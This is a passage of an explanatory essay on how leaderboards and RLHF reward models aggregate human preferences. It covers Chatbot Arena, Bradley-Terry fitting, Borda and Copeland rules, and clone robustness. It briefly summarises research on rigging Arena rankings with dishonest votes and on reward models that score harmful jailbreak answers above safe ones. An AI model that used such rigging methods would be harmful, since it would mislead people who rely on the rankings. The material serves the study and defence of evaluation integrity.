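Visitors tend to prefer long answers with headings and lists. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced a ranking that adjusts for this. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add style terms to the Bradley-Terry model. With length alone, the log-odds that A beats B become

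r(A) − r(B) + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

before a further step that puts the style terms on a common scale. The ratio makes 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. The model estimates γ together with the scores, partly from how the same two models do against each other when their answers differ in length by different amounts. If γ were 0.6, an answer twice as long as its rival would win 55 per cent of the time between equally good models. A model that won exactly 55 per cent of its votes with answers twice as long as its opponents' would then rank level with them.

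The published version also adjusts for headings, lists and bold text, but length had by far the largest effect. With the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena later applied the same method to votes from ordinary chats that it converts into comparisons partway through. In these comparisons, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to.

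Community Notes also uses extra terms to absorb approval that its designers don't want to reward, but the case for doing so is weaker in Chatbot Arena. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that length and quality may have a common cause, such as a step-by-step explanation, in which case the adjustment would penalise a model for being helpful. Some voters may also want longer answers even when the extra length doesn't improve accuracy. The adjusted ranking is a useful estimate of how people would vote if all answers had the same style, but it doesn't show which answers they actually preferred.

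### Private tests and unequal data

Developers can test unreleased models on the site under code names and choose which to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several other institutions, argues that this distorts the ranking. The researchers found that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI received 19.2 and 20.4 per cent of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. Cohere had an interest in the matter, and the researchers say they began asking questions after one of their own models appeared less often than proprietary ones, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

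Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Replying to the paper, Arena's operators estimated this effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as new votes arrive. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 identical variants' scores would on average be about 14 points too high. If the site then collected 27,000 more votes and pooled them with the first 3,000, the excess would fall to about 1.4 points.

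Even a temporary gain of 11 points can matter when a developer announces a new model. In an example that LMArena published with its ranking code, 11 extra points would have lifted DeepSeek R1 from seventh place to fourth.

Developers gain a larger advantage by choosing between variants that really differ, and the two sides disagree about whether this is a problem. The operators argue that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is true if "better" means more popular with the site's visitors. In April 2025 it emerged that Meta's entry on the leaderboard was a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human voters. The operators said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer. They also added the public version to the leaderboard and tightened their rules.

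LMArena has since changed how it reports such scores, but it still allows private tests. It used to flag scores when a developer had tested more than ten variants at once. Since September 2025, it has labeled a model that was first tested privately as "preliminary" until the model receives enough votes after its release. The label addresses lucky scores, but developers can still gain an advantage by trying many variants.

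Reweighting doesn't fully answer the complaint about unequal data either. It stops frequent appearances from raising a model's score directly, but a model that appears more often still gets a more precise score. Its developer may also learn more about what voters like, since Arena shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even limited extra data can improve a model's performance on prompts like the site's by up to 112 per cent in relative terms. The figure comes from the researchers' training experiments, not from a measured rise on the public leaderboard.

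### How few votes decide the top rank

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In one set of about 57,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough. They looked for the most influential votes, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. Still, first place can depend on a couple of mistaken clicks.

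This is less surprising given how small the gaps between scores are. In LMArena's published example, second and third place are 4.5 points apart. With that gap, the higher model would win about 507 of 1,000 direct votes, so removing 13 of its wins would tie them. As defined in the earlier section on vote streams, the third-placed model is an ε-winner of that contest even when ε is very small.

Arena now publishes a range of ranks for each model to show this uncertainty. The best rank in the range is one more than the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own, and Arena calculates the worst rank in a similar way. In LMArena's example, Grok 4 comes third with 1093 points, but its interval runs from 1078 to 1108, so it could rank anywhere from second to eighth among the ten models listed. Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearly first.

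Confidence intervals account for random variation in the votes, but not for deliberate manipulation. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) added simulated dishonest votes to about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred could raise a model's rank. Some of these votes were on comparisons that didn't include the model. The Bradley-Terry fit links all the scores, so a vote between two rivals can also change a third model's score. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives and gives manipulators more opportunities.

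Hiding the models' names makes rigging harder, and Arena also filters its data. It limits how many votes on the most repeated prompts can count, which removes about 10 per cent of all votes, and it discards conversations in which users try to make a model identify itself. Since September 2025 it has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Arena says this filter targets arbitrary voting, but a sincere voter with unusual tastes could produce a similar pattern. A simulation on past votes cannot show how well these defences work together against a real rigging campaign.

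### Ranking without a single scale

Elo and Bradley-Terry both assume that every comparison can be described by one score per model, so they cannot represent a majority cycle. Copeland's rule and ranked pairs don't need this assumption. Copeland's rule counts head-to-head wins, and ranked pairs resolves a cycle by discarding its narrowest majority.

Soft Condorcet Optimization still gives each model a number, but uses the numbers only to rank the models. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that conflicts with the fewest individual comparisons, and the method uses a smooth approximation of this rule so that it can adjust the numbers gradually as votes arrive. In the colour example, ranking blue over red over green conflicts with four of the fifteen comparisons, and ranking red first conflicts with five. Blue therefore wins, although Bradley-Terry puts red first. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues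 (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, note that the method's optimum always ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one.

The same researchers compared ways of ranking AI agents when a system chooses one task and two agents at a time and must give a ranking after every result. Soft Condorcet Optimization and Elo did about equally well on synthetic data, but Soft Condorcet Optimization was significantly better on data from agents playing Atari games. Elo was still consistently reliable in practice despite its theoretical weaknesses.

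In a larger test on language models, Elo and two of the voting rules, Copeland and ranked pairs, all produced the same ranking. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate platform, run by the data science site Kaggle, where models play games against each other. Eight models played 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them. The researchers counted a vote for one model over another whenever it scored higher in a game. The head-to-head majorities contained no cycle.

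Copeland and ranked pairs agreed because there was no cycle, and without a cycle both follow the majority order. Elo can still differ, as the colour example shows. For Elo to agree too, the sizes of the majorities must also fit a single scale reasonably closely, as they apparently did in Werewolf.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also drew repeated random samples from their games. Samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, while samples as large as the full data set averaged 0.05. Most cycles in the small samples were therefore noise. If a leaderboard switched to ranked pairs too early, many of the cycles it resolved would have disappeared with more data.

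Copeland and ranked pairs also need data on nearly every pair of models. When the researchers ranked 28 two-model teams instead of single models, 48 per cent of the possible comparisons had no data, and the top three teams tied under Copeland. A leaderboard of a hundred models has 4,950 pairs, so a new model would need votes against many opponents before these rules could rank it reliably. Bradley-Terry can rank it after a few hundred votes against some of them, because it assumes that results against one opponent predict results against the others.

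Werewolf also has an objective winner, while Chatbot Arena's visitors want different things from an answer, so agreement between the rules in one game is weak evidence about the votes on Chatbot Arena. A direct test would apply all these rules to the site's public data and check whether any cycles persist as each pair gets more votes.

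## Annotator comparisons in RLHF: the voting rule inside the reward model

Chatbot Arena publishes the scores it fits to visitors' votes, whereas developers who use RLHF train a language model on such scores. Both usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model. In RLHF, each recorded comparison adds one term to the reward model's loss:

loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))))

The loss on a comparison is 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. Training reduces the total loss, so conflicting comparisons shift the scores in opposite directions until their effects balance.

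The sum doesn't identify who made each comparison, so two annotators who disagree have the same effect as one who changes their mind. Annotators who make more comparisons have more influence, just as users who send more signals do on a feed.

### A stream handled in batches

Anthropic trained its 2022 assistant, an early RLHF chatbot, on a stream of preference data handled in batches. Annotators compared answers from recent versions of the assistant, and about once a week Anthropic retrained the reward model and the policy with the new comparisons. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) describes how annotators judged the answers against stated principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

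If developers pool all the batches and refit, the order of the batches doesn't matter, but the fit averages over any change in preferences, as it does on Chatbot Arena.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context as anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. The date of a comparison is one example, as are the annotator's identity, income and reading of the instructions. The loss determines how the reward model combines preferences across these differences.

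### Why the scores follow the Borda count

For one prompt with m answers, let p(a, b) be the share of the population that prefers answer a to answer b, and let p(a, a) be ½. The Borda score B(a) is the average of p(a, b) over all m answers b. The theorem applies when developers have unlimited data and compare every pair equally often, and when the reward model can give each answer any score, regardless of the others. The scores r with the lowest loss then rank the answers by Borda score, so r(a) is greater than r(b) exactly when B(a) is greater than B(b).

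The proof has four steps.

1. Let s(a, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) be the share that the model predicts will prefer a to b. The average loss on this pair is −p(a, b) log s(a, b) − (1 − p(a, b)) log(1 − s(a, b)). Its derivative with respect to r(a) is s(a, b) − p(a, b). Raising a's score therefore lowers the loss on this pair as long as the model underestimates a's support.

2. At the minimum, the derivative of the total loss with respect to each score is zero. For every answer a, the predicted shares s(a, b) over all its rivals therefore add up to the same total as the true shares p(a, b). The model can be wrong about every pair, but each answer's errors must cancel out.

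3. Now include the comparison of a with itself, which adds ½ to both totals, and divide by m. The true side becomes B(a), and the predicted side becomes the average of s(a, c) over all m answers c.

4. Define f(t) as the average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − r(c)))) over all m answers c. This is the predicted win rate of an answer with score t. Because of step 3, the same function f applies to every answer, and B(a) = f(r(a)). Each term of f rises with t, so f does too. A higher Borda score therefore always means a higher reward, and the reverse.

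The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite scores. No such minimum exists if one group of answers wins every comparison against the rest, because raising that group's scores further always lowers the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty on squared scores. The theorem still holds because B(a) then equals f(r(a)) plus a positive multiple of r(a), and this sum also increases with r(a).

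Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929, and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. All three assumed that the model's scores generated the preferences. Under that assumption, the Borda order, the majority order and the order of the true scores are the same, so the choice of voting rule doesn't affect the ranking. Anderson and co-authors stated the theorem in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF in 2023.

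### The majority's favourite in second place

In the colour example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, the fitted scores are about 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green, so blue, the majority's favourite, ranks second. The table compares the model's predictions with the true shares.

| Preference | True share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
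| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

All three predictions are off by 18 points, and the errors cancel as step 2 requires. The model underestimates red's lead over green and overestimates red's share against blue, so red's predicted shares add up to 140 per cent, the same as its true shares.

How much this matters depends on how hard developers optimise the policy. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(β × reward), where a higher β means stronger optimisation. If the three colours start equally likely, red gets 51 per cent, blue 38 per cent and green 11 per cent at β = 1, while red gets over 95 per cent at β = 10.

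### What Borda rewards

Borda favours answers that are broadly acceptable. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda score is its average percentile, meaning the share of answers that a person likes less, averaged across people. Red does well because everyone ranks it first or second. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, which seems a reasonable aim for a chatbot that has to serve people who disagree. Percentiles also limit the influence of extreme views, since nobody can rank an answer higher than first, however strongly they feel.

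One objection is that broad acceptability favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Another is that Borda can overrule a majority. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that Borda satisfies Pareto efficiency but not pairwise majority consistency, which requires a rule to return the ranking formed by the pairwise majorities whenever there is one. In the colour example, the majorities form the ranking blue, red, green.

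Borda can also give too little weight to a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. These users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20 per cent gain 20 units. An answer that mentions it benefits users by 3.2 units on average but loses four out of five comparisons.

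A defender of majority rule can't use this example against Borda, because with only two answers the two rules agree. The difficulty is that comparisons don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The colours show why:

| Possible benefits | Two red supporters | Three blue supporters | Average |
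|---|---|---|---|
| Blue supporters care more | red 2, green 1, blue 0 | blue 10, red 1, green 0 | blue 6, red 1.4, green 0.4 |
| Red supporters care more | red 10, green 1, blue 0 | blue 2, red 1, green 0 | red 4.6, blue 1.2, green 0.4 |

Both rows produce the same comparisons, so any method that uses only comparisons must give both the same ranking. Borda puts red first, which is right in the second row and wrong in the first, where even the majority agrees with the average. The Borda order generally matches the order of average benefit if people's departures from that average are random, independent and equally spread for every answer. These conditions may hold for careless labelling, but not for the Pell Grant, where the disagreement is specific to one kind of answer.

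Borda also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of the three blue supporters claim to prefer green to red, red falls from 7 points to 5, and blue wins with 6. Annotators with a shared aim could mark down the main rival of their favourite answer even without seeing how others vote.

### One score for two instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's published comparisons to test the effect of hidden context. In half of the comparisons, annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, without labeling the combined data to show which instruction applied to each comparison. They then gave the models pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

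| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Identified the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness did no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. The combined model recognised them well, but it scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. A successful jailbreak produces an answer that is very helpful and very harmful, and a single score trades one off against the other without recording that the two standards conflicted.

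The researchers' alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range indicates that annotators disagreed or applied different standards. In one version, differences between answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the combined data. The method detected the conflict between the two instructions without any information about them.

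Detecting the conflict didn't by itself reduce the number of harmful choices. A second version of the method preferred the harmful answer 32.1 per cent of the time when answers were ranked by their average scores. Ranking them by the bottom 1 per cent of each range instead cut this to 13.4 per cent and left accuracy on ordinary prompts at 66.2 per cent. In effect, this changes the voting rule by giving a small group that strongly dislikes an answer something close to a veto. A veto makes sense for dangerous instructions but would be a poor way to settle disagreements about writing style. The experiment tested only the reward models' choices, not the behaviour of chatbots trained on them.

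### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Developers can change the voting rule without changing the loss function. If several annotators compare each pair, developers can keep only the majority label. Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems do this because they consider the minority labels noise. In the colour example, the 3–2 majority for blue over red then counts the same as the 5–0 majority for red over green.

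With majority labels, the fitted scores follow the Copeland rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, and it also follows from the Borda theorem. Every share p(a, b) is 0 or 1, so adding up an answer's shares counts its head-to-head wins, as Copeland does. Blue has two wins, red one and green none. Because blue wins every comparison, its score would grow without limit if training didn't include the penalty on large scores.

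Copeland always ranks a Condorcet winner first, but it does not account for the size of each majority. In Conitzer and colleagues' 23-voter example, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Each option has one win, so majority labels produce a three-way tie, even though C wins by the largest margin.

A majority vote among a few annotators may also differ from the majority of the population. Suppose a large population is split in the same way as the five people, and developers label each pair many times, each time by a majority vote of a new random group. With groups of three, blue beats red in 65 per cent of the votes and beats green equally often. Red always beats green, so blue needs to win more than two thirds of its votes to overtake red. With groups of five, blue wins 68 per cent. The size of the labelling group can therefore change which colour the reward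 model ranks first.

### One label per comparison

Labelling each pair several times is expensive, so developers often collect only one label. Xiao and colleagues prove that if exactly one annotator compares each pair of answers to a prompt, the reward model satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. Different annotators may label different pairs, and the labels may form a cycle. They suggest that this result helps explain why RLHF works well in practice.

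Despite appearances, this is compatible with the Borda theorem, because "majority" means something different in each result. The Borda theorem concerns shares of a whole population, while Xiao and colleagues count the recorded labels. With one label per pair, the majority is a single person, so every recorded share is 0 or 1, and Borda and Copeland give the same ranking.

The reward model can therefore match every recorded majority and still conflict with the population's preferences. In the colour example, suppose each pair is labelled by a randomly chosen person, independently of the others.

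| Recorded labels | Probability | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Red beats blue and green | 40% | Red |
| Blue beats red and green | 36% | Blue |
| The labels form a cycle | 24% | Three-way tie |

Blue, the population's Condorcet winner, comes first barely a third of the time.

A different difficulty arises when one annotator labels every pair for a prompt. Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2022 procedure, in which an annotator ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, producing 6 to 36 comparisons. One person's consistent ranking contains no cycles, so the theorem implies only that the reward model reproduces that ranking. In Arrow's terms, the annotator is the dictator for that prompt, though the dictator differs between prompts.

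A real reward model doesn't fit each prompt separately, because it gives similar scores to similar answers. If developers collect one label per pair for thousands of close variants of the colour question, about 60 per cent of the labels will favour blue over red, and nearly all will favour red over green. A model that treats the variants alike will learn roughly these population shares, so its ranking will again follow the Borda count. The theorem about single labels therefore best describes a model that memorises each prompt, while the Borda theorem best describes one that generalises across prompts. Xiao and colleagues call the majority consistency of current practice largely incidental, a result of saving money on labels, and recommend using the majority label if developers start collecting several per pair.

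### How often majorities form cycles

No scores can agree with a majority cycle, whatever the voting rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyses a cycle of three answers in which each majority is two thirds, as in the three-person colour cycle. To predict these shares, each answer's score would have to exceed the next one's by log 2, or about 0.69. The three differences would then add up to 2.08, but score differences around any loop must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

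Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, scores that agree with every majority exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. But training may not find those scores, as the five-person colour example shows.

Liu and colleagues also show that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. With n answers and at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

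1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Each annotator must have a strict ranking of all the answers, drawn independently of the other annotators' rankings. In the simplest version, every possible ranking is equally likely. A more general version gives each answer a weight between fixed limits. Each annotator then builds a ranking by drawing answers one at a time, with chances proportional to the weights of those that remain.

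A short calculation shows why this happens when all rankings are equally likely. Three annotators can rank three answers in 216 ways, 12 of which produce a cycle, so the probability of a cycle is about 5.6 per cent. A list of 30 answers can be split into ten separate groups of three, each with an independent chance of a cycle. The probability that at least one group has a cycle is 44 per cent, and for 300 answers it is 99.7 per cent. These figures would be higher if they included overlapping groups, which can also contain cycles.

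The result requires the number of answers to grow, although Dong and colleagues describe it as an effect of a growing pool of annotators. For a fixed list of answers with different weights, adding annotators makes the majorities follow the order of the weights, and cycles disappear. For example, if one answer has a weight of 3 and another a weight of 2, each annotator has a 60 per cent chance of preferring the first. A majority of three annotators prefers it 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 does so 98 per cent of the time.

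These assumptions probably exaggerate the problem for many prompts. Annotators' rankings depend on the facts when they all prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, and 300 sampled answers may contain only a few that differ in substance. A cycle among poor answers would also do little harm, since the policy should rarely produce them. However, under the same assumptions, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists also falls towards zero as the number of answers, n, grows. With three annotators, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves it. On questions of opinion with many distinct answers, there may often be no majority favourite for a reward model to learn.

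### Strength of preference in the labels

Many developers ask annotators how strongly they prefer an answer, then discard most of that information before training. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) report in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* that Anthropic's 2022 annotators used an eight-point scale, with four degrees of preference for each answer. Other projects added a neutral point. Developers typically reduced these grades to a choice between two answers, sometimes keeping ties.

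Kagrecha and colleagues illustrate the information lost in binary labels with two public policies, one on abortion and one on traffic. If 60 per cent of people approve of each, binary labels make the policies look equally popular. Graded labels might show that views on abortion cluster at the two extremes while views on traffic are mild.

The reduction can also change which answer wins. Kagrecha and colleagues describe a type of loss that ignores grades below a cut-off, so that the reward model doesn't have to separate answers of similar quality. If the three blue supporters only slightly prefer blue to red and the two red supporters strongly prefer red, binary labels give blue a 3–2 win. A cut-off that removes slight preferences gives red a 2–0 win. The cut-off excludes people with mild preferences from the vote, though developers may see it as a way to remove noise.

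To measure how useful grades are, Kagrecha and colleagues asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, and also converted the answers to five-point and binary versions. They then used answers from up to 20 participants to predict how the other 19 had answered. One method averaged the available answers and adjusted the result towards a typical distribution. The other trained a small neural network on earlier questions to learn how each person's answers related to those of the 19.

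With binary answers, the network had almost no advantage, needing about 17 people to match the average of 18. With five-point answers it needed only about 10, or 44 per cent fewer, and with 11-point answers it needed 54 per cent fewer. On accuracy measures closer to those in RLHF, the savings fell to 29 per cent with five points and 36 per cent with 11. Grades help because they reveal each person's grading habits. A mildly negative grade from someone who is usually harsh may mean that most other people will approve, but a binary label doesn't distinguish mild from strong disapproval.

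The network needs extra data to learn these habits. In the researchers' example, averaging 20 grades for each of 10,000 questions takes 200,000 grades. The network reaches similar accuracy with 160,000, including its training data, which is 20 per cent fewer. The researchers didn't train a reward model or a chatbot with either method, so they assume that better predictions of people's answers would lead to equally good models from fewer grades.

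The saving also requires giving up anonymity, because the network uses the identity of the person who gave each grade and can give some people more weight than others. It learns whose grades best predict the rest of the group, which could reduce the influence of people with unusual views. It does not learn whether one person's "strongly prefer" reflects a stronger feeling than another's.

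## How the choice of compared answers and the form of the reward model change the ranking

An answer's Borda score depends on which answers people compare it with. Halpern and colleagues define the score as the chance that a random person prefers the answer to one drawn at random from the distribution of compared answers (the comparison distribution). The Borda theorem still holds if some answers appear more often than others, provided developers draw the two answers in each pair independently. The answers that appear more often then count for more in the average.

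In the colour example, red wins 40 points more often than blue against green, but 10 points less often against either of the other colours. If green makes up a share g of the compared answers, red's Borda score minus blue's is

0.4g − 0.1(1 − g) = 0.5g − 0.1

Red therefore comes first if green makes up more than a fifth of the compared answers, and blue comes first if green makes up less.

In RLHF, these shares change if developers collect comparisons in rounds, because each round uses answers from the updated policy, as *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) explains. Suppose the three colours start out equally likely, so that red wins the first round. With moderate optimisation (β = 1 in the previous section), the policy produces red 51 per cent of the time, blue 38 per cent and green 11 per cent. If the second round's comparisons come from this policy, blue's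 Borda score is 0.56 and red's is 0.52. A reward model trained only on that round would put blue first, even though people's preferences have not changed. Pooling equal numbers of comparisons from both rounds would give the two colours almost equal scores.

This isn't obviously a fault. As green disappears, red gets less credit for beating it, and the ranking comes closer to the result of a direct vote between red and blue. It also seems reasonable to judge an answer against others that the chatbot might give. But the final ranking then depends on how many rounds the developers ran and which comparisons they kept.

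Developers can instead compare the current policy's answers with those of the original model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) tested both options with a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons. After the second round, both trained policies beat the original model about 87 per cent of the time, but the one trained on pairs from the current policy had a higher average reward (−3.35 against −4.09). Once new answers nearly always beat the old ones, comparing the two gives little information about which new answers are best.

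### Near-copies of one answer

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, and the reward model may treat each wording as a separate option. Suppose the answers being compared are red, blue, green and k near-copies of red. People are evenly split between red and each copy, so each copy adds 0.5 to red's total of pairwise win rates. Blue beats each copy 60 per cent of the time, so each copy adds 0.6 to blue's total.

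| Near-copies of red | Red's total | Blue's total | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | Red |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | Red |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Tie |
| 3 | 2.9 | 3.0 | Blue |
| k | 1.4 + 0.5k | 1.2 + 0.6k | Blue if k is above 2 |

Adding enough paraphrases of red to the list makes red lose, because they reduce green's share of the list to less than a fifth. Copies of blue would have the same effect, while copies of green would increase red's lead. Anyone who can add answers to the data can therefore change the winner without voting.

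In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a training method robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one leaves the two answers' scores within δ of each other and moves no existing answer's score by more than δ. The definition assumes that the recorded win rates match the population's, so a method can't fail the test merely by learning from better data. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit with a penalty on large scores lacks this property.

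Their remedy gives each answer a weight equal to the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. In their example, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and three answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third answer is added at (0.9, 1), the copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the third answer's weight drops to 0.025. The first two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, so the copy has little effect on the overall fit.

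In the colour example, suppose this method gives a third of the weight to blue, a third to green, and a third to red and its copies combined. Red then stays first however many copies there are. But if green's region covered less than a fifth of the space, blue would come first, with or without copies. The weighting stops copies from changing the ranking, but it does not determine which ranking is right. Halpern and colleagues write that developers no longer have to detect duplicates, but must specify when two answers count as close.

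The method has other drawbacks. An isolated answer gets a large weight even if it is isolated because it makes no sense. In a stream, every new answer changes its neighbours' weights, so developers must keep recalculating them. The proof also requires many comparisons of every pair, but a new answer may appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest clustering similar answers to address this problem.

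They also had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance, then tried both methods on the resulting data. With the standard method, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art overtook it when the researchers added near-copies. The averages barely changed with the weighted method. The researchers built the data to illustrate the problem, so the experiment doesn't show how often it arises in practice.

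### Scores calculated from features

The Borda theorem assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, so it cannot change one answer's score without changing others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* analyses the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of the features, with weights learned in training. A reward model has this form when its pretrained network is kept fixed and only a final linear layer is trained.

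Under this restriction, the reward model can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the lower-ranked answer. In this example, the features are length and accuracy, both measured relative to answer C. Two annotators value accuracy twice as much as length. A third dislikes length and ignores accuracy. All three compare every pair of answers, and the last column shows the scores with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss.

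| Answer | Length | Accuracy | Value to each of the two | Value to the third | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

All three annotators prefer D to C, because D is slightly shorter and slightly more accurate, yet C gets the higher score. This violates Pareto efficiency. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because two of the three annotators rank the answers A, B, D, C from best to worst, and weights of 1 for length and 2 for accuracy would reproduce their ranking.

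The cause is the disagreement over the other five pairs. Opinion on each pair splits two to one, so the loss on each is lowest when the scores differ by log 2 (about 0.69). The fitted weights, 0.33 for length and 0.21 for accuracy, keep all five gaps between 0.33 and 0.87. If accuracy had twice the weight of length, A's lead over C would be four times its lead over B, and the fit would be worse. Ranking D and C in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss, because they are nearly identical. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited "budget", in which common comparisons and comparisons between very different answers have the most influence.

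The practical harm in this example is small because a score difference of 0.001 would barely affect the policy. If D differed from C by 0.1 on each feature instead of 0.01, the fit would rank them correctly. The general proof in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* also relies on near-identical answers. It covers a broad family of convex losses, but it shows only that failures exist, not that they are common.

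Unanimity is also rare among a large group of annotators. It is more likely when the "voters" are a few written principles, and Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more in that case. For example, an answer could be more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another and still get a lower reward.

### Better models, better data or a different rule

Using a more flexible reward model doesn't, in general, prevent the Pareto failure. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure persists for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, with suitable limits on their parameters. But more flexible models need larger counterexamples. The polynomial proof uses 8 answers for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and transformers.

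They also show that the right choice of comparisons can restore Pareto efficiency when rewards are linear. The difference between two compared answers has a direction in feature space, which describes how they differ, and a length, which measures by how much. If the differences cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, Pareto efficiency holds even for pairs that nobody compared. Covering all directions evenly is not enough without equal lengths. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before calculating the loss, which would be enough to put D above C in the example. To cover all directions, they may have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones.

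Rescaling gives a choice between two paraphrases as much influence as a choice between very different answers. If annotators choose between paraphrases almost at random, the reward model will therefore learn more from noise. The clone-robust method instead gives less weight to answers that have many near-copies, so developers who want both properties would have to balance them.

Majority consistency can still fail with ideal data, but it may not be desirable here. Suppose every annotator holds one of two sets of weights. A majority-consistent rule must adopt the first set in full if 51 per cent of annotators hold it, and switch entirely to the second if that share falls to 49 per cent. A compromise between the two sets might serve everyone better.

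*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proposes changing the rule instead. Training on majority labels restores majority consistency, but any rule that uses only the direction of each majority must sometimes violate Pareto efficiency in the linear model. The proposed rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, therefore also uses unanimous preferences. It ranks first the answer with the most head-to-head wins among those that some set of weights could put first without contradicting a unanimous preference. It fills second place the same way, and so on down the list. Checking whether an answer is eligible for a place requires solving a small linear program, so the rule is practical to compute for a moderate number of answers. In the example, it produces the ranking A, B, D, C.

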